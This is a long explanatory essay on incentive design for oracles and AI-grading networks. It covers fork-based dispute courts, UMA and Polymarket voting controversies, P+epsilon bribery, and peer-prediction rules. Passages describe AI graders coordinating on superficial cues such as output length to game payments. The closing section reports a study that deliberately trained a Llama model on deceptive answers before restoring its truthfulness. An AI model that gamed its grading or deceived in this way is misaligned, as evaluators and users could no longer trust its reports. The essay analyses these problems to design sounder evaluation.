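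Kleros's remedy for a captured vote is a fork. Kleros (2021) describes a planned final court, open to every PNK holder, for cases that had used up their appeals. Voters there could offer to move to a new version of Kleros if enough holders, for example 40%, did the same. They could also say that a case was too subjective to be worth a fork. That option matters for grading, where a long dispute can result from vague criteria rather than cheating.

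### Chainlink's second tier and EigenLayer's forks

*Chainlink 2.0*, a 2021 white paper, describes a scheme meant to make bribery expensive before a dispute reaches the last stage. An ordinary set of nodes reports first, and any of them can raise an alert that the answer is wrong. An alert sends the question to a second tier, which is slower and more expensive but more reliable. If the second tier upholds the alert, the nodes that misreported lose their deposits, and only the alerting node with the highest priority receives the reward.

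Because that reward could go to any node, a briber has to offer every node more than the reward. Suppose 20 nodes each deposit $10,000. A false answer needs about half of them, so whoever raised an alert would receive roughly $100,000. Buying the silence of all 20 would therefore cost about $2 million, ten times their combined deposits. With 40 nodes, total deposits double to $400,000, but the bribe quadruples to $8 million. In general, n nodes with deposits of d require a bribe of about dn²/2. The cost of bribery grows faster than total stake as nodes join, though larger deposits from the same nodes raise both in proportion.

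The calculation assumes that the nodes have different owners, that a second tier answers correctly and the briber can't influence it, and that the nodes can detect that the answer is false. If every node's grader missed the same trial, no node will raise an alert, and the false answer will pass without a bribe.

EigenLayer is a platform that lets people who have staked ether use the same stake to back other services. The people who use and value its token make the final decision in disputes. Its 2024 white paper on the EIGEN token separates faults that code can prove from "intersubjective" faults, which code can't prove but all reasonable observers would recognise. For example, code can prove that a computer signed two contradictory records, but not that an oracle was wrong to report a price of $1 for a bitcoin. To punish an intersubjective fault, a challenger creates a new version of EIGEN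 in which the offenders have lost their stake, and everyone else decides which version to treat as real.

This resembles Augur's fork, but EigenLayer splits its token into two linked parts so that ordinary holders don't have to act every time someone starts a fork. The remedy still works only if nearly everyone agrees. If the hospital's review had cited a study that doesn't exist, most observers would agree on the fault after searching for the study. They might well disagree about whether one omitted trial overturns the conclusion, and then neither version of the token would clearly be the right one.

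### A fixed model with a supermajority to overturn it

Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* (2026) proposes that an AI model give the first answer, with its weights and prompt fixed before anyone places a bet. Token holders could overturn that answer only with a supermajority, a share α of the vote greater than half. The proposal responds to UMA votes in which a few large holders prevailed. Gensyn, which builds blockchain infrastructure for machine learning, is developing such an oracle and so has an interest in the argument.

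Let ε be the probability that the model's report is wrong, and suppose that every voter except the attacker recognises the truth and votes for it. An attacker then has two possible openings:

1. The report is right, with probability 1 − ε. The attacker has to overturn it, which takes a share α of the votes.
2. The report is wrong, with probability ε. The attacker only has to stop the others from correcting it, which takes slightly more than 1 − α.

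Gensyn scores the ease of an attack as one minus the share of votes it takes, and multiplies that by the probability of the opening. The system's exposure is the larger of the two results:

exposure = max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), εα}

Raising α shrinks the first term and enlarges the second, so the maximum is lowest where they are equal. Setting (1 − ε)(1 − α) = εα and expanding the left side gives 1 − ε − α + εα = εα, so α = 1 − ε. The exposure at that point is ε(1 − ε). For a model that is wrong 5% of the time:

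| Share needed to overturn | Model is right | Model is wrong | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% |
| 65% | 33.25% | 3.25% | 33.25% |
| 95% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 4.75% |
| 99% | 0.95% | 4.95% | 4.95% |

The best threshold is a 95% supermajority, which gives an exposure of 4.75%. This exposure isn't the probability of a wrong final answer, because an attacker with 6% of the votes can keep all of the model's wrong reports from being overturned, and one in twenty of its reports is wrong. Gensyn's comparison with UMA uses a 50% threshold, although UMA's documentation now gives 65%.

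The result also requires a report that nobody with money at stake can influence. If an attacker can choose the first answer, ε can be anything from 0 to 1, and the worst case becomes the larger of α and 1 − α, which is at least one half. A simple majority is then the best available rule. Gensyn argues that UMA is in this position because its proposers can see who has bet on what before they answer. Fixing a model in advance prevents this influence for a question about rain. In grading, the model reads a text from someone who wants a good grade and may have written it to get a high grade from that model. Gensyn leaves manipulated inputs to later work.

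The premise that the other voters recognise the truth is even harder to satisfy. Suppose there is no attacker, but the voters are operators using AI graders, and 20% of the graders miss the same trial that the first model missed. The other 80% vote to correct the grade. That would pass under a simple majority or UMA's 65% rule, but not at a 95% threshold, so the wrong grade stands. Even if 100 voters make mistakes independently and each has a 95% chance of spotting the error, at least 95 of them spot it only about 62% of the time.

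Requiring a supermajority therefore protects right answers from large token holders, but also makes wrong answers harder to correct. That is worthwhile if voters can look up the answer. If their graders tend to err on the same questions as the first model, the vote corrects little, and the final error rate stays near the model's 5%. Gensyn acknowledges that language models make systematic errors, and suggests auditing a model on old questions with known answers before using it. It also suggests setting the threshold case by case from the model's stated confidence, so that overturning a report with 80% confidence would take 80% of the vote. That would help only when the model reports low confidence in its wrong answers.

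### Finding the error and convincing the last panel

All these designs depend on somebody noticing that an answer is wrong. In prediction markets, traders with money on the outcome do much of this checking anyway, but perhaps nobody outside the hospital cares about its literature review. Suppose an outsider spends 10 tokens checking each review and earns 40 for each successful challenge. Even if every justified challenge succeeds, the search is profitable only when more than a quarter of the reviews are bad. At an error rate of 5%, the outsider spends 200 tokens for each 40 earned, so a review may go unchallenged during the challenge window only because nobody checked it.

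Someone who finds an error still has to predict the last panel's verdict. The hospital's challenger gains 40 tokens by winning and loses 50 by losing, so a challenge makes sense only if the chance of winning is above 50/90, or about 56%. The chance that the panel will agree with the challenger can be much lower than the chance that the challenger is right.

Disputes have an advantage over asking more graders, because recognising an error is often easier than finding it. Once a researcher points out a trial that the answer missed, the new graders only have to read that paper and judge whether it overturns the conclusion. A challenge can therefore succeed even if every panel member would have missed the trial alone. However, the panel must still be able to find the relevant evidence. Kleros expected attackers to try to overwhelm jurors with irrelevant material, so it planned to charge for submissions.

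The advantage disappears if the graders misjudge the trial even after reading it, perhaps because they all give too much weight to the larger number of favourable studies. A researcher who expects this and puts the chance of winning at 50% would expect to lose 5 tokens on average by challenging. Even a researcher who is certain that the review is wrong may therefore have good reason not to challenge it, unless the last stage is decided by people who can judge the trial for themselves.

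## Why reporters paid to agree may not report the truth

Ordinary reporters make the same calculation as the challenger. The network pays them for matching a verdict that other people decide, so they may care more about what they expect the others to say than about what they believe.

### The voting game

Suppose a reporter earns R for matching the consensus, loses P for missing it, and gets nothing for staying out. If q is the reporter's chance of matching, voting earns on average

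qR − (1 − q)P

which is positive only if

q > P/(R + P)

In the hospital's network, each of the five reporters who matched the consensus earned 22 tokens and each of the two who missed it lost 20. If we treat those amounts as fixed (they depend on how the vote splits), a reporter breaks even with a 20/42, or about 48%, chance of matching. On a yes/no question, one answer always has at least an even chance of winning, so even an operator who hasn't opened the review can expect a profit by picking the likelier one. To deter operators who are less than 80% sure of matching, the network would have to take four times as much from losers as it pays winners, or 88 tokens. But that would also deter careful operators from the hardest reviews.

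The same formula applies to disputes. According to *Resolution*, a documentation page from the prediction market Polymarket, someone disputing a proposed answer typically posts $750 and, if they win, gains $375, half of the proposer's bond. Disputing therefore breaks even when the probability of winning is 750/1,125, or two thirds. A trader with money on the outcome may dispute even when that probability is much lower.

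If staying out also costs an amount A, the threshold falls to (P − A)/(R + P). At launch, UMA charged stakers as much for missing a vote as for getting it wrong, so A equaled P and the threshold was zero, which meant that even a staker who knew nothing about the question was better off guessing than not voting.

The more serious problem is that q is the chance of matching the consensus, which may be far from the chance of being right. Suppose one of the seven graders finds the missing trial, and its operator is 95% sure that the review is not acceptable. The operator also knows that most graders don't search for omitted studies, and puts the chance of a "not acceptable" consensus at only 25%. Its expected payments are:

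- for reporting "not acceptable", 0.25 × 22 − 0.75 × 20 = −9.5 tokens
- for reporting "acceptable", 0.75 × 22 − 0.25 × 20 = +11.5 tokens

The operator expects to end up with 21 more tokens by submitting a grade it believes is false. Neither calculation uses its 95% confidence. A dispute stage would change this only if the operator expected somebody to challenge the grade and win.

The same pressure affects which grader an operator buys. A specialised grader that is right 95% of the time but matches the consensus 80% of the time earns an average of 13.6 tokens per review. A popular grader that is right 85% of the time but matches the consensus 95% of the time earns 19.9. The operator therefore earns more by buying the popular one, even if both cost the same.

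In game theory, a set of strategies is an equilibrium if nobody can gain by changing only their own. Honest reporting can be an equilibrium here. If the other six operators report what their graders find, and the graders are usually right, the seventh does best by reporting honestly too. But if the other six always report "acceptable", the seventh does best by doing the same. Everyone reporting the opposite of the truth would also be an equilibrium.

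Always reporting "acceptable" even pays better than honesty. When all seven reporters agree, nobody forfeits any stake, so each gets a seventh of the 70-token fee, or 10 tokens. If running a competent grader costs 2 tokens, an honest operator keeps 8, while one who reports "acceptable" without running a grader keeps all 10.

Buterin argued that SchellingCoin would work because the truth would stand out from the other possible answers. That depends on what reporters expect each other to say, and the payments don't make them expect the truth. The assumption is plausible for a city's temperature. But if nine out of ten literature reviews pass, "acceptable" may stand out more than whatever a thorough reading would find. Peer prediction, a family of payment rules that don't reward mere agreement, is designed to make it unprofitable for reporters to all answer "acceptable" without reading the reviews.

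### A bribe that can cost nothing

An outsider can also change which answer reporters expect to win. Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, described a way to do this that Andrew Miller had thought of earlier that month. (The P in the name is the reward, not the penalty, and epsilon is a small extra amount.)

Take a vote with a reward of R for matching the majority and no penalty, on a review whose correct grade is "not acceptable". A briber sets up a smart contract that promises R + ε to everyone who reports "acceptable", but only if "acceptable" loses. A reporter then faces these payments:

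| Majority of the others | Report "not acceptable" | Report "acceptable", no bribe | Report "acceptable", with the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not acceptable" | R | 0 | R + ε |
| "Acceptable" | 0 | R | R |

With the bribe on offer, "acceptable" pays more in both rows. If every reporter therefore reports "acceptable", it wins unanimously and the briber owes nothing. Reporters who are sure the attack will fail have the same incentive to report "acceptable", because the briber has promised to compensate them if it does fail.

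Where reporters also put up a stake, the bribe has to cover the penalty. In the hospital's network, it must be more than 22 + 20 = 42 tokens. At 43, someone who reports "acceptable" and loses ends up with 23 tokens instead of 22. To make the promise credible, the contract must hold the money in advance. No more than three of the seven reporters can be on the losing side, so a model developer who wanted a good grade would need to lock up only 3 × 43 = 129 tokens, and would get them all back if the attack worked.

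The table omits the case in which a reporter's own vote decides the result. If the other six split three to three, the seventh is in the majority either way and earns R. A four-to-three vote against the bribed answer can therefore be stable, because none of the four gains by switching and the other three collect the bribe. Buterin considered a similar plan, in which voters coordinate so that just over half report the truth. The plan is fragile because, if voters choose at random with agreed probabilities, anyone who gains by voting for the bribed answer slightly more often gains more by always voting for it, and the honest majority disappears.

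Appeals are another possible defence, though Buterin found that they help less than they seem to. If a later round decides who deserved payment in this one, a briber has to corrupt the later round too, and the round after that. But if voters expect the briber to pay everyone in one distant round, whatever the outcome, they have a reason to side with the briber in every round before it, so corrupting thousands of rounds costs little more than corrupting one.

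Sztorc proposed countering the attack by putting larger deposits at risk and taking more from the minority as the vote gets closer, up to the whole deposit when it is nearly even. If the hospital's reporters could lose their full 100-token stakes, the bribe would have to exceed 122 tokens each instead of 42. The attack would still work, but only for someone who could show they had the money. The threat of a fork raises the required bribe further, as long as outsiders can recognise the false report.

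Sealed votes offer no protection against bribery, because the bribe contract can read the votes from the blockchain once reporters reveal them. Hiding the votes permanently would make it harder for a briber to know whom to pay, but the network would then need to pay and penalise reporters without disclosing how each one voted.

Buterin pointed out that Bitcoin has the same weakness in theory. When the reward for adding a block was 25 bitcoins, an attacker could have promised 25.01 to anyone who worked on a false version of the ledger, payable only if that version lost. Bitcoin survived anyway, perhaps because enough participants would not cooperate with an attack. He thought staked voting might also work in practice despite being unsound in theory.

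### UMA's record on Polymarket

Polymarket tests that possibility with large sums of money. Disputes there are rare. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 4,334 disputes among 2,123,464 proposed answers up to 1 September 2026, or about 0.2%, in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*. Nechepurenko had found a share of 1% among far fewer proposals.

The number of disputes is nevertheless growing. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reported that more than 1,150 markets had gone to arbitration in 2026 by mid-May, already more than in all of 2025. Neither figure is an error rate, because some disputes challenge correct answers and some wrong answers go undisputed.

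Two votes in 2025 damaged UMA's reputation. In one market, users bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. UMA's voters settled it as "yes" in March, though the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. In another, users bet on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July. He wore a black jacket and matching trousers to a NATO summit in June, and many news outlets called the outfit a suit, but UMA's voters settled on "no". Polymarket Guide's *Why the Changes Were Made* lists both among the controversies that led to later reforms. By August, according to Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025), Polymarket faced a growing backlash from users over how it settled bets.

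The Wall Street Journal then examined who was voting. Chepkova summarises its 2026 analysis of blockchain records:

- At least 60% of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts.
- In roughly one in five disputes, at least one voter had money on the outcome.
- In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

The first figure shows only that most voters also use Polymarket. The second is stronger evidence of a problem, and it may be too low because voters can bet from wallets that nobody has linked to them. But a single small bet is enough for a dispute to be counted, and the figure doesn't show how often voters with bets changed a result.

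Even so, UMA's penalties are too small to offset the winnings from a large bet. Suppose a voter has staked tokens worth $1 million and loses 0.1% of them, or $1,000, for a wrong vote. If the same voter would win $50,000 from a false outcome, voting for it is profitable if the vote raises its chance by more than two percentage points. A false result might also lower the token's price, but each voter bears only part of that loss and keeps all of the winnings.

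Concentrated holdings make it more likely that one vote matters. If ten wallets held half of all staked tokens and voted together, they would need only 30% of the remaining tokens to reach UMA's 65% threshold. The Journal's figures don't show that the largest wallets vote together, but smaller voters have good reason to guess how those wallets will vote and follow them.

Unlike Buterin's two prisoners, UMA's voters can talk to each other. Disputed Polymarket questions go through a debate of 24 to 48 hours in UMA's chat channels before the vote. The debate lets someone with good evidence inform the rest, and it also lets voters find out which answer is likely to win.

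A prominent voter known as Scout admitted to regularly voting on markets in which he held positions. UMA.rocks, a group he belonged to, removed him over allegations of market manipulation. He told the Journal that the alternative to traders with a conflict of interest was "morons with no conflict of interest". He is partly right, because people who bet on a question have a reason to study it, while a disinterested voter who stands to lose 0.1% has little reason to read beyond the chat. But a bettor's knowledge improves the result only if the bettor uses it honestly. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports that a July 2026 lawsuit alleges Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

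### What UMA and Polymarket changed

UMA argues that most of the trouble came from bad first answers, and that it has reduced those. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reports that in August 2025 UMA's token holders voted to let only approved users propose answers to Polymarket questions. UMA argued that even a small share of wrong or premature proposals created needless disputes, and that experienced proposers make fewer mistakes. It reported fewer bad proposals and far fewer unnecessary disputes in the first month under the new rule (5 September to 8 October) than in August. Anyone can still dispute an answer, and the token vote is still final. UMA's documentation also describes an automated review system that gives people longer to challenge suspicious proposals.

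These are sensible measures, though comparing two months can't separate the effect of the approved list from that of a change in the questions. They also address the proposers, while the Journal's findings were about the voters, who are the same people with the same bets as before.

Protocol V2, the set of contracts Polymarket introduced in November 2026, also kept the vote. Polymarket's documentation from that month describes the same steps as in May, ending in a vote of UMA token holders if someone disputes the second proposal as well as the first. It also repeats that anyone can propose an answer, although UMA has a list of approved proposers.

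The changes mostly affect who runs the steps around the vote. OpenZeppelin (2026), which audited the new code, describes a UMA-owned contract that replaces the previous link between Polymarket and the oracle. Polymarket registers a question, UMA's software opens the request, and an authorised account must settle it, though the code sets no deadline. The audit treats all of these authorised parties as fully trusted. It also mentions that a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can settle a market directly. Polymarket now also has an aggregator contract that accepts results from several reporting modules, which should make it easier to add or replace an oracle.

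A program, rather than UMA, settles markets on whether an asset's price will go up or down. It compares two average prices from Chainlink, so voters have nothing to interpret. Polymarket adopted those averages in August, before Protocol V2.

The Paypers reported that a future Polymarket token might replace UMA's in settling disputes. As of late November, Polymarket's changelog still referred to UMA voting rounds for disputed markets. A new token would have the same problem if its holders also placed bets.

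### Interested voters and unclear questions

Changing the voters would not have settled every dispute. One way to tell what went wrong in a particular case is to imagine asking well-informed people with no money at stake. If they would all give the same answer and the vote produced another, the incentives failed. If they would disagree, the wording of the question didn't determine an answer.

Zelensky's suit belongs mostly to the second kind. Everyone could see the same photographs, but people disagreed about what counts as a suit. A $345 million market on peace with Iran had the same problem in June 2026. The two sides had reached an interim agreement, but the contract required a "permanent" one, according to Dina (2026) in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*. Polymarket also wrote an unclear question about its own US platform. Traders bet more than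 $59 million on whether it would launch before the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). The company opened the platform to a small group of testers in November, and traders couldn't agree on whether that made it "live".

The minerals vote is harder to classify. The wording was unclear enough that someone could argue in good faith that Ukraine had agreed in principle by March, but that made "yes" easier to defend for anyone who had bet on it. Unclear wording also makes the truth less likely to stand out, so a reporter who wants to match the consensus has more reason to watch the largest holders.

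Of the two problems, unclear questions apply more directly to grading AI outputs, because "acceptable" is at least as vague as "suit". If specialists disagree about whether the missing trial overturns the review's conclusion, larger stakes would only make each operator try harder to predict how the others will interpret the criteria.

More specific criteria would help, and so would letting reporters say that the criteria don't determine an answer. Polymarket has a similar rule, under which each share pays 50 cents when neither outcome applies. In such cases, a grading network could return the stakes and ask the hospital to rewrite its criteria. But reporters could safely choose that option only if they expected enough others to choose it too.

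Conflicts of interest carry over only partly to grading AI outputs. Hardly anyone will bet on the grade of a hospital's literature review, so a randomly drawn operator probably doesn't care which grade wins. But the developer of the model that wrote the review does care, especially if the grades feed a public leaderboard, and could bribe reporters or run its own graders. A network can reduce that risk by excluding developers it can identify. Even reporters with no outside interest face pressure to match the others whenever agreement determines their payment.

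Human voters made the ambiguity obvious by arguing about it. But seven AI graders built on similar models might all interpret "acceptable" the same way and give the same verdict on a review that specialists would disagree about.

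## Peer prediction: paying for informative reports

Under peer prediction, a reporter earns more when its report helps predict what another reporter will say. A reporter that always answers "acceptable" may match its peers most of the time, but its reports don't help anyone predict which reviews the peers will reject.

Economists and computer scientists developed these rules for customer reviews, image labelling and students grading each other's essays. Most of the results are theorems about idealised reporters, so whether they apply to real reporters depends on how well the assumptions fit.

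### Rules for a single question

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the original peer prediction rule in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). The rule converts each reporter's verdict into a forecast of another reporter's verdict and pays for that forecast's accuracy. It calculates the payment with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to earn the most by stating their true probabilities. The logarithmic version pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other reporter's verdict.

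Suppose 95% of reviews are acceptable, and two graders are each right 80% of the time with independent errors. If one grader finds a fault, the other will still report "acceptable" 70% of the time, because faults are rare and false alarms are fairly common. Paying graders simply for agreeing therefore rewards the operator for hiding the fault. Miller's rule treats a report of "not acceptable" as a 70% forecast that the peer will say "acceptable", and a report of "acceptable" as a 79% forecast. The operator believes the figure is 70%, so it expects a score of −0.614 if it reports honestly and −0.640 if it lies. These scores are always negative, so a network would add a constant. The gap is small, but the network can widen it by multiplying all the payments.

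According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), this was the first rule to make honesty a strict equilibrium without verification, meaning that a grader who lies while the others are honest expects to earn less. The theorem assumes that the designer knows how the graders' findings are correlated. In the example, the network needs the 95% and 80% figures to convert verdicts into forecasts, and a hospital without an answer key can't easily measure either.

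The rule also leaves a more profitable way to be lazy. If both operators always report "acceptable", each scores −0.233 on every review, compared with an average of −0.535 for honest grading. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, cite a 2005 proof that when two reporters give only a yes/no verdict on a single question, any rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

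In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Drazen Prelec removed the need to know the correlations in advance by asking each reporter for both a verdict and a forecast of how many others would give each verdict. A verdict earns more if it is more common than the reporters predicted, and a forecast earns more the closer it is to the actual split.

This can reward a minority. Suppose all seven operators forecast that 10% of reports would be "not acceptable", but two of the hospital's seven graders find the missing trial and report that verdict. "Not acceptable" is then nearly three times as common as predicted, so it earns ln(0.286/0.10), or about 1.05. "Acceptable" is less common than predicted, at 71% instead of 90%, so it earns −0.23. Under majority rule, the two dissenters would each have lost 20 tokens.

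Prelec's theorem assumes that reporters start from the same beliefs, and it guarantees an honest equilibrium only with an unlimited number of them, as Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Later researchers adapted the idea to small groups. Shnayder and colleagues still prefer to ask only for verdicts, because people are "notoriously bad at reasoning about probabilities". That matters less for AI graders, which can easily output a forecast, but they would have to predict the other graders' verdicts well. If none of the seven finds the trial, nobody votes "not acceptable", so there is no minority to reward.

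### Comparing agreement across many items

Another way to avoid needing the correlations is to have reporters grade many similar items, an approach that *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) traces to Dasgupta and Ghosh. Their rule, from *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013), picks an item that two reporters have both graded and pays 1 if they agree. It then compares one reporter's verdict on a second item with the other's verdict on a third, and subtracts 1 if they match. The subtraction removes agreement that comes from habit.

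Suppose 80% of outputs are acceptable, and two graders are each right 90% of the time, independently. On the same item, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

Each grader reports "acceptable" on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of items. On two different items, their verdicts therefore match with probability

0.74² + 0.26² ≈ 0.615

Honest grading earns the difference, about 0.205. If both graders always say "acceptable", they agree on every item but also across different items, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. A payment based only on agreement would give them 1 for always saying "acceptable" and only 0.82 for grading honestly.

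More generally, if the graders are right with probabilities a₁ and a₂ and a share p of the outputs is acceptable, the expected payment is

2(2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1) · p(1 − p)

A more accurate grader therefore earns more, as long as the errors are independent. With a peer that is right 90% of the time, the specialised grader from the earlier example (95% accuracy) earns 0.230 per item and the popular one (85%) earns 0.179, whereas the popular one earned more under plain agreement.

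Under this formula, honest work also earns little when faults are rare. If 95% of outputs are acceptable, two graders with 90% accuracy each earn 0.061 points per item. To cover a grading cost of 2 tokens per review, the network would have to pay about 33 tokens per point, compared with about 10 when 80% are acceptable.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's theorem covers yes/no verdicts. It assumes that the graders' findings are positively correlated, that the items are statistically alike before anyone examines them, and that graders can't tell which items will earn the bonus. Two graders then earn strictly more by both reporting honestly than by any other pair of strategies, except that they earn the same if both always report the opposite of what they find. Shnayder and colleagues note that two graders and three items are enough for this result.

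Scores from 1 to 5 are harder because when one grader gives a 4, the other becomes more likely to give a 4 and perhaps also a 5. If only exact matches count, the two can earn more by reporting every 4 as a 5. Shnayder and colleagues prove that exact matching is safe if, whatever grade one grader gives, the other becomes less likely to give any different grade. They checked this condition on 325,523 assessments by students of each other's work in 17 online courses. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

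Their own rule, correlated agreement, counts two grades as a match whenever they tend to occur together, so a 4 and a 5 could match. They prove that no pair of strategies pays more than honesty and that a grader who ignores the items expects to earn zero. The designer needs to know only which pairs of grades are positively correlated, and can estimate this from the reports if there are enough items. The rule can lose some detail, because if 4 and 5 have the same pattern of correlations, a grader loses nothing by reporting one as the other. Honesty is strictly best if no two grades have the same pattern, according to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021).

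### A shared cue that pays better than grading

These theorems assume that a grader can either examine an item properly or learn nothing about it. In practice, every output has features that anyone can see at a glance, such as its length.

Suppose half of the outputs are long, and length has nothing to do with quality. Two operators report "acceptable" for every long output and "not acceptable" for every short one. They always agree on the same item, and they match on different items half the time:

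| What both graders do | Agreement on the same item | Agreement across items | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always report "acceptable" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grade honestly with 90% accuracy | 0.82 | 0.615 | 0.205 |
| Grade honestly with perfect accuracy | 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Report only whether the output is long | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Reporting length pays more than twice as much as honest grading and takes almost no effort. It even pays more than perfect grading, because this rule pays at most 0.5 on average for a yes/no verdict, and honest graders could earn that much only if they made no mistakes and exactly half the outputs were acceptable.

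If only one operator switches to grading by length, that operator earns zero, because the other grader's honest verdicts are unrelated to length. Honest grading therefore remains an equilibrium. Both operators have to switch to earn anything from grading by length, but they may not need to coordinate, because their graders may already be influenced by length.

Gao and colleagues show that the problem extends far beyond this rule. In their model, careful evaluation takes effort, but everyone can observe some irrelevant cue without effort, such as the number of grammatical mistakes in an essay. They consider all rules that base payments on the reports alone and don't require the designer to know how the findings are distributed. They prove that for every such rule, there is some setting in which all reporters would do better by reporting the cue.

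The proof is short. If a cue's statistical pattern across reporters exactly matches that of careful verdicts, reporters who use the cue receive the same payments, because payments depend only on the reports, and they avoid the effort of careful work. Such cues are easy to make. Gao and colleagues mention hashing an item's description, which gives everyone the same random-looking number. Operators running software could do this with a line of code.

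The theorem doesn't show that reporters will find a cue and use it. In some experiments, people reported truthfully, while in another they settled on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues suggest that participants in one of the more encouraging experiments may have found it harder to coordinate because there were many possible answers. A network that asks for "acceptable" or "not acceptable" makes coordination easier.

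Shnayder and colleagues also show that graders have no reason to use a cue if honest grading has a higher expected payment than any cue could earn. The example is far from meeting this condition. A more balanced set of reviews would not be enough, since graders with 90% accuracy would earn only 0.32 even if half the reviews were unacceptable. Gao and colleagues propose comparing some reports with trusted grades instead.

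Peer prediction also assumes that reporters care only about what the rule pays them. *Evidence Markets* rejects peer prediction because people who checked the evidence in its market could also have bets that depended on it. The paper cites earlier work showing that overcoming outside interests generally requires larger payments for checking. In a grading network, the payments would have to outweigh whatever the developer of the graded model was willing to offer reporters.

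### Using the last report in place of the truth

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, take a different approach and let reporters see each other's answers. Operators arrive one at a time, look at all the earlier reports, and state a probability that the review is acceptable. After each report, the market closes with a fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The final report then takes the place of the missing outcome. Every operator except the last few earns

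r · ln(q/p) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

where p is the previous operator's report, q is the operator's own and r is the final one. The last few get a flat fee.

Suppose the market stands at 80% "acceptable" when an operator finds the missing trial and moves the market to 30%. If later operators look at the trial and the final report is 10%, the operator earns 1.03. If they ignore it and the final report is 80%, the operator loses 0.53. An operator who repeats the previous report earns nothing, so operators aren't rewarded for all giving the same uninformed answer.

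An operator in this market might be tempted to exaggerate, hoping to push later reports in the same direction. Srinivasan and colleagues show that this temptation fades as more graders with independent information report afterwards. Their bound on the difference between an operator's own belief and what it expects the final report to be is

¼ · ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) · (1 − δ)ᵏ

where k is the number of independent findings available to the final reporter but not to the operator. The constant δ measures how informative each finding is, and η is the lowest probability of any finding. For yes/no graders that are right 90% of the time, η is 0.1 and 1 − δ is 0.6, so 11 later graders bring the difference below one percentage point. For graders that are right only 60% of the time, it takes 149.

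With enough later findings, an operator does strictly best by reporting its true belief, provided the others do the same. The proof assumes that all operators are rational, care only about average earnings and start with the same beliefs. It also assumes that their findings are independent given the true grade. If the 11 later operators all run copies of one model, they add little more information than a single grader would.

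In this market, by contrast, the first operator to report according to a shared cue such as length may earn something, but those who repeat the cue leave the probability unchanged and earn nothing. The final probability could still reflect length more than quality.

These results don't extend to an ordinary market that pays out at its own closing price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares such a market to a bubble, since nothing outside it determines what a share is worth. The survey describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which its organisers settled at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly. But the traders had expected the real results to decide their payments, so this is little evidence of how they would have behaved if they had expected to be paid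 at the final prices.

### Testing peer prediction on language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to AI models directly. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's exact answer is, first without seeing another participant's answer and then with it. The second participant's score is the increase in log-probability:

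log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

If seeing the source's answer raises the probability of the target's answer from 10% to 40%, the source scores ln 4, or about 1.39. If it lowers the probability to 5%, the source loses 0.69. The method adds up these scores over every pair of participants and every expert. In the experiments, the expert's input also included three earlier questions with both participants' answers, to show how they tended to respond. Because the method compares whole texts, including the reasoning, it can score long answers for which a majority vote would make no sense.

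Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems:

- If all participants and experts share the same initial beliefs, honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays any of them more on average.
- If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts with beliefs drawn from the same population, and the differences are not too large.

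In both theorems, an honest participant is one that gives its own answer, which may be wrong.

The second theorem requires at least this many participants and as many experts:

16(I₀ + L₀)/ε · log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

I₀ limits how strongly one answer can be associated with another, L₀ limits how far beliefs differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers. ε is the most anyone can gain by lying, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With I₀ + L₀ = 2, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and four possible answers, the formula gives about 1,470 participants and 1,470 experts. The main experiments used four participants and one expert, so the theorem is little direct support for them, though smaller groups may still work.

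The experiments covered 37,079 questions in 85 subjects and used models ranging in size from 135 million to 405 billion parameters. Most of the models date from 2024 and are much less capable than current ones. The questions had known answers, but Qiu and colleagues used the answers only to check the results.

In the main training experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the grades of an ordinary AI judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The same peer prediction training had little effect on a Llama model that had not been trained to deceive, so it seems to have restored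 truthfulness without adding much ability.

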